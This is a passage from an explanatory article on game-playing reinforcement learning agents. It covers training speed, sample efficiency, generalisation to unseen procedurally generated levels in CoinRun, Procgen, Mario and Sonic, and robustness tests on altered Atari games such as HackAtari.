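Training that takes seconds can still use a lot of play. Suarez reports 3 to 5 million steps a second for small networks. At that speed, 20 to 30 seconds of training on *Breakout* would amount to 60 to 150 million steps. DQN trained for 50 million steps per game in 2015. The comparison is rough because the games differ, but it provides no evidence that the newer agent learns from less play.

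### Rebuilt games and the originals

A clone of *Pong* can run much faster than the original because it doesn't have to imitate a 1977 console. On the real Atari games, PufferLib 2.0 trained at up to 30,000 steps a second, a small fraction of its speed on its own games. Truong and colleagues used the same algorithm and network on both kinds of game, and reached 175,000 steps a second on the original Atari games and about a million on clones of them.

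The JAXtari games are meant to play like the originals, and the team checked them against manuals and in side-by-side comparisons. PPO also learns at a similar pace on both versions, but small differences in timing, collisions and random events remain. Delfosse and colleagues write that such details are enough to prevent a trained policy from transferring directly between two versions of a game. An agent that masters JAXtari's *Pong* in minutes may therefore fail at the original.

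The agents also trained without sticky actions. Instead, each episode began with up to 30 idle steps, which guard less well against memorised button presses. This does not affect the speed figures, but it makes the scores weaker evidence that the agents respond to the screen.

Fast training makes a lack of transfer less of a problem in one respect. If an agent fails on a new level, a researcher can train another agent in minutes, provided the level can run in a fast simulator. The same speed makes it practical to train on thousands of levels, or to test many agents on modified games, as JAXtari does.

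### Training times for Mario

JAXtari and the PlayTrain test set contain no version of Mario, so their speeds do not directly apply to it. A tutorial for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, trains a variant of DQN on the original Nintendo game and gives rough estimates of about 20 hours on a GPU and 80 hours on a CPU. These estimates are guidance for users rather than controlled measurements, and a faster emulator or another algorithm could change them a great deal.

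An agent that chooses once every four frames makes 15 decisions a second when Mario runs at normal speed. A million decisions then take 18.5 hours, and 100 million take 77 days, the same as on Atari. Emulators can run the game faster, but many modern commercial games cannot be sped up, so the only way to shorten training is to run more copies at once. A thousand copies would cut 77 days to just under two hours, though each would need its own share of a computer capable of running the game.

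### The runs behind OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

The systems that beat professional players needed far more computing than any of the Atari agents. OpenAI Five trained for ten months before its match against the world champions in 2019. OpenAI estimated that this took about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations a second for a day. The system played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of *Dota 2* during those ten months. Late in development, it was learning from about a million frames a second.

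DeepMind trained the AlphaStar agents of December 2018 for 14 days, using 16 of Google's TPU chips for each agent. In that time, each agent played up to 200 years of *StarCraft II*, or up to about 5,200 times real-time speed. DeepMind trained the version that reached the top of the official ladder in 2019 for 44 days, running 12 agents together on 32 TPU chips each, for a total of 384 chips.

These projects would have taken too long on one machine. Their agents also practiced far more than professional players do. A person who played *Dota 2* for eight hours a day would need 135,000 years to get as much practice as OpenAI Five.

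### When more copies stop helping

Running more copies of the game gives the learner a more accurate estimate of how to improve the policy, but each added copy helps less. The random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of samples, so four times as much experience only halves the error. Beyond some point, the same experience would be more useful if it were split into several smaller rounds, with the policy improved after each one.

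Adamski and colleagues tried making larger changes after larger training rounds by doubling the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.002. Their agents often learned to play well, then abruptly forgot how and scored zero until the end of training.

Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, found a case where running more copies of the environment does raise the final result. PPO agents often stop improving well below the best possible return. The researchers traced some of these plateaus to a policy that changes too much after each round, based on too little experience, so it keeps moving back and forth around a good solution without settling on it.

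To test this explanation, the researchers took agents that had stopped improving and constrained them to stay closer to their earlier policies. The agents immediately started learning again. When the researchers loosened the constraint on agents that were doing well, performance fell back to the lower plateau.

Running more copies has a similar effect if the learner keeps the same learning rate and batch size and works through more batches per round. Each round then contains more experience, and PPO's limit keeps the new policy close to the same starting point for longer. In Kinetix, a two-dimensional physics simulation with many tasks, standard PPO setups stopped improving before 10 billion steps. With more than a million copies, performance rose steadily up to a trillion steps.

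This result is better and took less time, but it required at least a hundred times as much experience. Beukman and colleagues also worked with simulated robots and physics tasks, so the result may not hold to the same degree in video games. In the JAXtari experiments, scores in many games levelled off well before 100 million steps. *Seaquest* was an exception. After 43 minutes of training, PPO scored more than 150,000 points and was still playing when the episode reached its time limit.

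Sparse rewards are harder to overcome with more hardware. Suppose an agent chooses at random among 18 possible actions and earns its first reward only after ten correct choices in a row. There are 18¹⁰, or about 3.6 trillion, possible sequences. At a million steps a second, playing that many sequences takes a little over a year. With 12 correct choices, it takes more than 400 years. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the first reward can be much further away. Many sequences may lead to it, so finding it by chance is not quite as unlikely as this calculation suggests, but better exploration helps far more than faster play.

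### Two hours of play

Sample efficiency, by contrast, is how much an agent can learn from a small amount of play, however long the computer takes. The usual test is Atari 100k, introduced by Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues in 2019, which gives an agent 100,000 steps in each of 26 Atari games. At four frames per step, this is 1.85 hours of play per game, close to the two hours of practice the human tester had for DQN's benchmark. JAXtari would get through those 100,000 steps in about two seconds at its average speed from images.

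In 2021, EfficientZero became the first agent to exceed the human benchmark on this test in both mean and median human-normalised score, with 194% and 109% respectively. It builds on MuZero and also looks ahead with a learned model. Its successor, EfficientZero V2, raised the mean to 243% and the median to 129% in 2024. As with the full Atari set, a few very high scores pull up the mean, and the agents train separately on each game.

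BBF, a 2023 agent from Google DeepMind and its academic partners, uses no such model and reached a mean of 225% and a median of 92%. It combines a larger network with heavy reuse of stored experience. In its standard setting, BBF updates its network eight times for every step of play, while DQN updated once every four steps, so BBF does 32 times as many updates per step, each on a larger network. The extra computation is worthwhile when a game runs only in real time, but not when it runs at a million steps a second.

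## Tests on unseen levels of the same game

When a program can generate levels for a game, researchers can test whether an agent has learned to play the game or only the levels it practised. They train the agent on one set of levels and then run it, with no further learning, on others from the same generator. In Mario and several similar games, agents trained on a hundred levels fail many new ones, while agents trained on thousands do much better. The number of levels needed varies widely between games, and agents that succeed on generated levels do not always succeed on levels that people designed.

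### The generalisation gap

Levels kept out of training are called held-out levels. The generalisation gap is an agent's performance on its training levels minus its performance on held-out levels. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) measured this gap with CoinRun, a simple platform game they built for this purpose. The character starts at the far left and must reach a single coin at the far right, past fixed and moving obstacles that kill on contact. The agent sees a small colour image and receives a reward only for collecting the coin.

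The researchers trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one more agent on a practically unlimited supply, so every attempt was on a new level. Each agent trained for 256 million steps. The table shows the share of levels on which the trained agents reached the coin, averaged over five runs. The agents in the table used the larger of two networks. The gaps are in percentage points, calculated from unrounded figures.

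| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on new levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 32.8 |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% | 12.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% | −0.2 |

The agent trained on 100 levels gets the coin 99.4% of the time on those levels but 66.6% of the time on unseen ones, a gap of 32.8 points. If agents were judged only on their training levels, this one would look slightly better than the agent trained on 16,000 levels.

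A smaller network, with the design DQN used in 2015, also started with a gap of almost 33 points, which narrowed to 1.7 points at 16,000 levels. But about a third of that narrowing came from a drop in its training success rate, from 99% to 89%. A gap can shrink because an agent does better on new levels or worse on training levels, so interpreting it requires both scores.

### Mario agents with up to 50,000 levels

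Arimura and colleagues applied this kind of test to Mario. They generated all the levels with a program and built four training sets of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 levels. During training, they sampled levels more often if the agent had visited them less. They tested the agent on 1,000 other levels, each with more than ten coins and more than ten enemies.

They trained three kinds of PPO agent, which differ only in their rewards. The runner's task is to finish the level, the collector also gathers coins and power-ups, and the killer also attacks enemies. At each step they receive:

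runner: r = 1.0 · ΔS + 5.0 · W

collector: r = 1.0 · ΔS + 5.0 · W + 2.5 · (ΔC + ΔM + ΔF)

killer: r = 1.0 · ΔS + 5.0 · W + 2.5 · ΔK

ΔS is the number of checkpoints Mario has just reached for the first time, with one checkpoint every 16 tiles. W is 1 when he wins the level and 0 otherwise. ΔC, ΔM and ΔF count newly collected coins, mushrooms and fire flowers. ΔK counts newly killed enemies, up to a limit for each 16-tile segment, so the agent cannot stay in one place and keep collecting reward for killing enemies that reappear.

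Since progress is rewarded only at checkpoints, an agent loses nothing by walking back a few tiles for a coin. Without discounting, a runner earns 15 points for completing a level with ten checkpoints. A collector that also picks up ten coins earns 40, so most of its return comes from the coins.

The table gives the share of the 1,000 unseen levels that each agent won.

| Training levels | Runner | Collector | Killer |
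|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1% | 20.2% | 22.2% |
| 1,000 | 46.2% | 53.5% | 54.0% |
| 10,000 | 63.0% | 75.1% | 82.3% |
| 50,000 | 64.8% | 85.5% | 68.0% |

Arimura and colleagues analysed the odds of winning (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) because percentages are hard to compare when some are near 0% and others near 100%. The runner's odds rose 18-fold, from about 0.10 (0.091/0.909) to about 1.84 (0.648/0.352), as the number of training levels rose 500-fold. Increasing the number of levels from 100 to 1,000 multiplied the odds by 8.6, the next increase to 10,000 doubled them, and the last increase to 50,000 added only 8%.

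The killer did worse when trained on 50,000 levels than on 10,000. All the agents trained for the same number of steps, so the one trained on 50,000 levels visited each level about a fifth as often. Arimura and colleagues suggest that fighting enemies is riskier than running or collecting and takes more practice to learn, but they did not test this with a longer training run.

The win rates are also generous, because a level counts as a win if any of ten attempts reaches the goal. The agents choose their moves partly at random, so the attempts differ. If the runner had the same chance on every level and every attempt, it would need only about a 10% chance per attempt to win 64.8% of levels within ten attempts. The collector would need about 18%. If instead each agent won some levels every time and others never, its success rate on a single attempt would equal its win rate in the table. The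 actual single-attempt rates probably lie between these extremes. The results therefore show that the agents can win most unseen levels, but not that they do so reliably.

The experiment varied the number of levels but did not measure how different they were. If the generator tends to repeat itself, 50,000 of its levels may be much less varied than one would expect from so many. Arimura and colleagues also give no win rates for the training levels, so the generalisation gap is unknown. The runner trained on 100 levels may have played those levels badly too.

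The agents kept their different styles on the unseen levels. After training on 50,000 levels, the collector picked up 84.5% of the coins and the runner 25.3%. None of them played much like a person. In situations recorded from human games, the agents' preferred action matched the human's only 1.5% of the time on average. Further training that also rewarded human-like actions raised this to 32%.

### Curiosity-driven agents on the original Mario levels

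Earlier researchers had far fewer levels to work with. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, trained an agent on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* without any reward from the game. Its only reward was for reaching situations that it could not predict:

r = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ(s′) is a list of numbers that describes the new screen, φ̂(s′) is the agent's prediction of that list, and η sets the scale of the reward. The network that produces this list learns by inferring which action the agent took between two successive screens. Its training therefore doesn't favor including things unrelated to the agent's actions, such as leaves moving in the wind. Without this step, an agent could earn reward forever by watching random noise.

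In Mario, unfamiliar screens mostly lie further to the right, and an agent that dies early sees few of them. The curious agent learned to dodge and kill enemies and crossed more than 30% of the level. It could not get past a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross.

Pathak and colleagues then tested the agent on the next two levels, first unchanged and then after further training (fine-tuning) on the new level. They compared it with agents trained only on that level. All the agents learned from curiosity alone. The table gives the average distance covered. The original agent averaged 711 on its own training level.

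| Agent | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Level 1, unchanged | 32 | 319 |
| Trained on Level 1, then 1.5 million steps on the new level | 466 | 98 |
| Trained only on the new level, 1.5 million steps | 400 | 12 |
| Trained only on the new level, longest run | 456 | 42 |

The unchanged agent went ten times as far on Level 3 as on Level 2. Pathak and colleagues attribute this difference to appearance, since Level 3 is a daytime scene like Level 1, while Level 2 is dark. This is plausible, but the levels also differ in layout and enemies, and the experiment did not vary colour separately.

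Fine-tuning helped on Level 2. The fine-tuned agent got beyond a distance of 600 on 43% of attempts, compared with 15% for an agent with the same amount of practice on that level, though the difference in their average distances was small relative to the spread between runs. On Level 3, fine-tuning made the agent much worse. It kept failing at the same difficult place, and once it had learned to predict everything before that point, it received almost no reward and its policy slowly got worse. The original agent had useful skills for Level 3, but the curiosity reward did not reinforce them.

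*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) repeated the fine-tuning test with two ways of describing the screen. Random features did well on the training level, while learned features appeared to carry over better to new levels.

### The Sonic benchmark

In *Gotta Learn Fast*, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) took 58 levels from three *Sonic the Hedgehog* games and set 11 aside for testing. These are platform games like *Super Mario Bros.*, and a level's score depends mainly on how far Sonic gets towards its end. Each test level came from the same part of a game as a training level, so its layout was new, but most of its objects and textures were familiar.

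The benchmark lets an agent practise on each test level for a million steps, or about 18.5 hours of play, so it does not test zero-shot play. The agent's score is its average over that whole period, and the maximum is between 9,000 and 10,000. Nichol and colleagues compared agents that started from scratch with agents that had first trained on the 47 training levels. They also had four people practise on the training levels for two hours and then play each test level for an hour.

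| Player | Average score on test levels |
|---|---|
| People | 7,438 |
| PPO, trained on the other levels first | 3,128 |
| Rainbow (a variant of DQN), trained on the other levels first | 2,969 |
| Rainbow, from scratch | 2,749 |
| JERK, a script that ignores the screen | 1,904 |
| PPO, from scratch | 1,489 |

Training on other levels doubled PPO's score and improved it on 10 of the 11 test levels, but the new score was only 14% higher than that of Rainbow trained from scratch. PPO trained from scratch even scored below JERK, which runs right with occasional jumps, backs up when it gets stuck, and increasingly repeats the button presses that have worked best.

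The benefit varied widely between levels. In one act of Green Hill Zone, the pre-trained PPO agent scored 8,769, slightly more than the human average of 8,166. In one act of Hydrocity Zone, it scored 1,250, while people averaged 7,146. Some levels require the player to go back left for a while, and the reward doesn't signal when to do so. In one such place, an average player needs 20 to 30 seconds to go back and regain the lost ground.

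The PPO agent kept improving on the 47 training levels after about 50 million steps, but the extra training no longer helped on the test levels. Its zero-shot score had stopped rising much earlier, after the first few million steps. CoinRun let researchers test whether the small number of levels was the cause, because its generator can supply as many levels as they need.

### Generated levels and hand-made levels

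Most games people play have hand-made levels, so it matters whether practice on generated levels prepares an agent for hand-made ones. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) tested this with simple versions of four arcade games. Each game came with five hand-made levels, and the researchers wrote a level generator for it.

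In one version of *Zelda*, the player must find a key and leave through a door without being killed. An agent trained on one hand-made level scored 6.97 out of 8 on that level. On the other four hand-made levels, it scored between −0.58 and 0.07, and random play did better on three of them. An agent trained on four hand-made levels played all four well but scored only 1.91 out of 8 on the fifth.

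The researchers then gave agents a newly generated level for every attempt. In one version, the levels became slightly harder after each win and slightly easier after each loss. After 100 million steps, the *Zelda* agent scored 4.51 out of a possible 6.87 on new, difficult levels from the generator. On the fifth hand-made level it scored 0.88, less than the agent that had practised on only four hand-made levels, which were more similar to the fifth than the generated levels were.

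The gap between generated and hand-made levels was wider in *Frogs*, in which the player crosses roads and rivers to reach the top of the screen. An agent trained with gradually rising difficulty won 57% of new, difficult generated levels but none of the hand-made ones. An agent trained only on the hardest levels never learned to play. In *Solarfox*, however, an agent earned 63% of the possible points on difficult generated levels and between 45% and 76% on the hand-made ones, though this result comes from a single training run.

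Justesen and colleagues looked for an explanation by comparing the layouts of generated and hand-made levels. In *Boulderdash*, all five hand-made levels were unlike anything the generator produced. One hand-made *Frogs* level has a river on the player's starting row, which the generator never produces. This difference does not explain the failure on the other four *Frogs* levels, and the researchers say the reason is not clear.

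These agents had adapted to their generator, much as the others had adapted to single levels. The Mario agents trained on 50,000 levels may also have adapted to theirs. Their training and test levels all came from the same generator, so their win rates may not apply to Nintendo's own levels.

### Why more levels help

An agent can succeed on a level by learning a rule that works everywhere, such as jumping at the edge of a pit, or by recognising the place and repeating what worked there. Both earn the same reward during training. Recognising a place helps only when the agent returns to it, which happens less often as the number of levels grows.

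The CoinRun agent with unlimited levels played about 2 million levels once each. With the same number of attempts, an agent with 100 levels would play each one about 20,000 times, and an agent with 16,000 levels would play each one about 125 times. OpenAI's blog post *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* puts the number of plays per level at thousands to millions, which is too high for the larger sets. Memorising a move that works on only one level improves the agent's average result by at most 1% if there are 100 levels and by almost nothing if there are 16,000, while a rule for handling pits helps on every level that has one.

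Agents rely on memorising more in some games than in others. In RandomMazes, also by Cobbe and colleagues, the agent sees only a small area around itself and must find a goal. After training on 16,000 mazes, it solved 99% of those mazes and 87% of new ones. With that many levels, the gap in CoinRun had almost disappeared, but the 12-point gap in RandomMazes fell below one point only with 64,000 levels. Knowing the route helps a lot in a maze. The agent must also remember where it has been, which the researchers think makes generalisation harder.

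Training on more levels can also improve scores on the training levels themselves. In CoinRun-Platforms, a harder version of CoinRun with several coins, the average training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 15.2 with 409,600. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to the mix of easy and hard levels, because once an agent learns skills that carry over, practice on easy levels prepares it for hard ones.

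Several of the same researchers later found this pattern in many of the 16 games of their Procgen benchmark, which include platformers, mazes and shooters. Levels within each game differ in layout, objects and background. For *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost all the games, agents trained on few levels did much worse on new levels than on their training levels, and closing this gap took as many as 10,000 training levels.

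In another experiment, the Procgen researchers used an endless supply of levels but always presented them in the same order. The agent started every attempt on the first level and moved on only when it succeeded, as in most commercial games. In most of the games, agents became competent on the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general. An agent that advances through *Super Mario Bros.* from World 1-1 trains in much the same way, so its progress may be a poor guide to how it would do on a new level.

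Training on many levels can also help an agent find its first reward. For eight of the games, the researchers chose a single difficult level where random play almost never reaches a reward. PPO's average return on these levels was still zero after 200 million steps. When there are many levels, some are easy enough to solve by accident, and what the agent learns on them can help with the rest.

Researchers can also reduce memorisation without adding levels. Agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels did better on new levels when researchers penalised large network weights, covered random parts of the image with coloured rectangles, or replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones. Adding randomness to the actions helped most. But in other researchers' maze experiments, cited by Cobbe and colleagues, sticky actions, which randomly repeat the agent's previous action, often failed to prevent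 memorisation. Larger networks improved performance on new levels in both CoinRun and Procgen.

### Recent Procgen results and random play

Much research, including *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) and *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), still trains agents on a small fixed set of 200 levels per game. This leaves plenty of room for improvement, which is useful for comparing training methods. The earlier experiments showed large gains from adding levels, so a set of this size is less useful for finding out how well agents can generalise.

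In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) argues that a generalization gap means little unless we know how a random player would score on the same levels. For each of eight Procgen games, he trained PPO agents on 200 levels and tested them on 100 others. The agents trained for only 8 million steps, so their scores are lower than those of standard agents. The table gives average returns for five of the games.

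| Game | Random play, new levels | Agent, new levels | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 1.22 |
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | −0.23 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 1.55 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 0.02 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 1.54 |

The CoinRun agent earned little more than half of the available 10 points on new levels. Its gap was only 0.02 because it had not yet learned to play the training levels well either. Miner and Heist have almost the same gap, but on new levels the Miner agent scored five times as much as random play, while the Heist agent did no better than random.

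In Heist, the player collects coloured keys in a maze to unlock the way to a gem. Keshari also trained Heist agents for 25 million steps, with more copies of the game running in parallel. Their average return on the 200 training levels rose to 6.94, about twice that of random play. On new levels it was 3.00, still about the same as random play.

The scores also depended on how the agent chose its actions. A PPO agent normally picks each action at random according to its learned probabilities, but a tester can make it always take the most probable one. In Miner, this change reduced the return on new levels from 5.93 to 0.60, about half the return of random play, possibly because an agent without randomness repeats the same failing action, while a partly random one eventually gets past the obstacle. The Mario agents may also have benefited from randomness, as each had ten partly random attempts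 at every level.

Keshari is an independent researcher, and most of his results come from six short training runs per game. But the comparison with random play is still a useful check on older results. He reads the original Procgen graphs as showing that agents trained longer on Heist also scored close to random play on new mazes.

### Does narrow training explain the failures?

In these tests, the agents may have failed only because they had trained on too few levels. A person who had practised a single Mario level ten thousand times might also struggle with the next one. If narrow training is the whole problem, adding enough levels should close the gap.

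The evidence largely supports the idea that training on enough levels closes the gap between training levels and new levels from the same generator. The gap practically disappeared in CoinRun at 16,000 training levels and in RandomMazes at 128,000, with no change to the training method. The Heist agents are not a counterexample, since they had only 200 levels. The evidence from Mario is less clear, because the runner hardly improved between 10,000 and 50,000 levels and still failed a third of the test levels in ten attempts. More training steps or a larger network might help, but Arimura and colleagues kept both the same for all training sets.

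Still, people need much less variety than agents do, and can cope with a new Sonic level without having played thousands of others. The human players had two hours of practice on the training levels and one hour on each test level, and they scored more than twice as much as the best agent. They also brought years of experience with the world and perhaps with other games, so they started with an advantage over the agents.

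The *Frogs* results are harder to reconcile with the reply that training was too narrow. That agent trained on a new level at every attempt and still won none of the hand-made levels, so its training levels lacked something that the hand-made ones required. The generator may have needed more variety, but if every failure counts as proof that training was too narrow, the explanation can no longer be tested. It is also of little practical help unless the generator's designer knows in advance which differences will matter.

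Even when an agent scores as well on unseen levels as on its training levels, the test covers only the things that vary between levels. In all these generated games, the rules and the goal are the same in training and testing, and the graphics come from the same stock of images, so a policy can depend on any of these without losing points. In CoinRun the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that looks for the coin and one that just runs right can do equally well on every held-out level. Researchers could tell them apart only by moving the coin.

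## Tests on altered versions of the same game

Researchers can check whether an agent depends on something that all its levels have in common, such as the colour of the ball or the way an opponent moves. They train the agent on the normal game, then have it play a version with one thing changed, without further training. Agents often lose most of their score in these tests, even when the change makes the game easier for people. How much researchers can learn about an agent from such a test depends on what they changed, how they chose the change, and how long human players had to get used to it.

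### Early tests

In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues trained an agent with A3C on a rebuilt version of *Breakout*, then raised the paddle by a few pixels. A person would hardly notice the difference, but the agent's score collapsed. The agent had only seen the paddle at one height, so its training had never required it to judge the ball's position relative to the paddle. The researchers' own system, which learned rules about how objects affect one another and used them to plan, still played well.

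Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, tested agents on the game modes and difficulty settings that the original programmers built into many Atari cartridges. In *Freeway*, for example, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, the modes differ in their traffic. DQN agents trained on the default mode often did badly on the others. The researchers then tried penalising large network weights and using dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. These standard remedies for memorisation improved the results but did not remove the problem.

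In the same year, Witty, Lee and colleagues rebuilt *Amidar*, in which the player paints a grid while avoiding enemies, so that they could edit any situation in the game. Their paper, *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reports that trained agents could fail after small edits that were not designed to trick them.

### Making games easier

An agent may score lower on an altered game because it relied on something that changed, or because the game became harder, in which case a person's score might fall too. Blüml and colleagues try to rule out greater difficulty by testing agents mainly on easier versions of their games. If people do no worse on these versions than on the originals, an agent's lower score is unlikely to be due to difficulty.

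HackAtari is a collection of more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games. One version of *Freeway* stops all the cars. In *Kangaroo*, a mother kangaroo climbs to her joey while monkeys punch her and throw coconuts. One variation removes both dangers. Other variations change only the colours, or shift the protective shields in *Space Invaders* by one or three pixels.

The source code of these games is not public, so HackAtari changes the console's memory while the game runs. This makes it easy to freeze, remove or recolour objects. HackAtari cannot change anything the game does not keep in memory, such as the position of the ladders in *Kangaroo*.

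### The opponent's paddle in *Pong*

In *Pong*, the computer's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can earn about as much reward by watching the paddle as by watching the ball, and training doesn't push the agent to rely on the ball. A shortcut is a cue, like the paddle's position, that predicts the right action in training but isn't what the task is about.

HackAtari separates the two cues with a variation called LazyEnemy. At every step, the program checks the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed. If the ball is moving towards the agent, the program resets the opponent's vertical position to its previous value, so the opponent's paddle stands still until the agent returns the ball. The ball behaves as before, but the opponent has less time to get into position.

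*Pong* scores run from −21 to 21. The PPO agent averaged 18 on the normal game and −15 against the lazy opponent. To compare drops across games, Blüml and colleagues subtract the score of random play from both results:

change = [(altered score − random) − (normal score − random)] / |normal score − random|

Random play is measured separately for each version, though in *Pong* it scores −20.6 in both. PPO scored 38.6 points above random play on the normal game and 5.6 points above it on the altered one, a drop of 85%. DQN did about the same. IMPALA's score fell only from 9 to 6, which reduced its lead over random play by 10%.

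Quentin Delfosse and colleagues had already found in 2024 that hiding the opponent or changing its behaviour lowers agents' scores. Together, these results make it likely, though not certain, that most of the agents use the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. LazyEnemy also produces screens that the agents have never seen, with the ball in one place and the paddle in another, and a network can play badly on unfamiliar screens for other reasons. A drop in score shows that the policy depends on the part of the game that changed, but it is weaker evidence of how the policy uses that part.

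### Measuring what a network attends to

Researchers can also look for shortcuts without altering the game by using saliency maps, which mark the parts of the screen that most influence a network's decision. These maps do not show what the agent uses each object for. Blüml and colleagues point out that for PPO agents in *Pong*, the maps highlight the ball and both paddles, which could lead a viewer to conclude that the agent understands the game.

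Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, try to make this evidence more reliable. They cite an earlier review which found that researchers had tested only 7% of the claims based on saliency maps by experiment. Instead of interpreting a few hand-picked images, they calculate how much each object matters on average over a fixed set of 50:

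h(o) = (1/N) Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) · Rₖ,ₒ(x)

Here x is one of the N images and k is a neuron in the network's last hidden layer. Rₖ is the neuron's influence on the output, and Rₖ,ₒ is the part of the neuron's relevance that comes from the pixels of object o. Suppose two neurons have influences of 0.6 and 0.3, and the ball accounts for 0.5 of the first neuron's relevance and 0.2 of the second's. The ball's value for that image is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.36. Since the images stay the same throughout training, any change in the values comes from changes in the network.

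Beylier and colleagues compared four algorithms on *Breakout*, *Pong*, *Space Invaders* and *Ms. Pac-Man*, and found that each produced a different attention pattern. They then recoloured parts of the *Breakout* screen, including the bricks, the score display and the wall, to see whether these differences were related to robustness. They report that the attention patterns were associated with measurable differences in behaviour. They still consider tests on altered games necessary, because attention values alone cannot show that a policy uses an object.

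### Results on 17 games

In their broadest comparison, Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 32 variations of 17 games. They used six algorithms that learn from the screen, including DQN, PPO and IMPALA, as well as several kinds of agent that receive information about objects. On average, every kind of agent scored significantly lower on the altered games.

Some purely visual changes ruined an agent's play. Recolouring the ball and paddle in *Breakout* cut PPO's score from 391 to 4. In *River Raid*, where the player flies a jet along a river, a change of colours reduced PPO's score from 16,186 to 368, well below the 1,476 that random play earns. In *Boxing*, PPO won by 99 points in the normal game but lost by 1 when its boxer was red.

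Some changes did not lower the agents' scores. PPO's score rose slightly when all the *Breakout* bricks were red, and its raw score rose on six of the 32 variations. In *Star Gunner*, a shooting game, IMPALA's score rose from 166,881 to 878,106 when one type of enemy stopped moving.

Two versions of *Freeway* show how much scores depend on the exact variation. Both versions stop all the cars, but one stops them at the edge of the screen. The table gives average scores.

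| Agent | Normal traffic | All cars stopped | All cars stopped at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 27 | 0 | 6 |
| C51 | 32 | 0 | 34 |
| PPO | 31 | 8 | 39 |
| IMPALA | 33 | 35 | 11 |

C51, a variant of DQN that predicts a range of possible returns instead of an average, scored nothing in one version and more than usual in the other. PPO did better than on the normal game when the cars were at the edge, and IMPALA did much worse. The other version had the opposite effect on both. A researcher who tested only one version could have concluded that either PPO or IMPALA was the robust agent, depending on the version. A single variation per game is therefore weak evidence about a particular algorithm, although the results across all 17 games are much more consistent.

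### The comparison with people

To check that people find the altered games easier, Blüml and colleagues recruited players online for 15 games, with one variation of each. Each person practised a single game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded the scores, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes. They give the number of participants as 128 in one place and 134 in another. They report in the appendix that 160 people completed the study and they kept the data from 128.

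People improved on 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learn from the screen, lost more than half its score above random play on 10 of them. The other algorithms had larger drops. The table shows average scores before and after the change on eight of the games.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong*, lazy opponent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
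| *Breakout*, ball and paddle recoloured | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| *Freeway*, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| *Space Invaders*, shields moved by three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| *Kangaroo*, no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| *Seaquest*, no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| *River Raid*, restricted firing | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 | 2,407 → 13,223 |
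| *Ms. Pac-Man*, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

Most of the agents failed to cross an empty road, and all of those that learn from the screen failed to climb when the monkeys were removed. These failures are hard to explain by difficulty, because both tasks are easier than the originals.

The study may make the gap look wider than it is. One reason is that the researchers chose these 15 variations partly because most of the agents had already done badly on them. The figure of 10 out of 15 therefore doesn't estimate how often agents fail when a game is made easier. The larger set of 32 variations is a better guide to that.

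People also always played the altered version last, after about half an hour of practice, and they could keep learning while they played it, whereas the agents could not learn during the test. Some of the human improvement probably comes from practice, and a control group that played the normal game twice would have shown how much.

The comparison also measures changes in score, not who plays better. People gained three points in *Pong* and IMPALA lost three, but IMPALA still won its matches and people still lost theirs by a wide margin. IMPALA outscored the human players on 12 of the 15 normal games and on 5 of the altered ones. The human players were beginners, and in *Boxing* they averaged less than random play in both versions.

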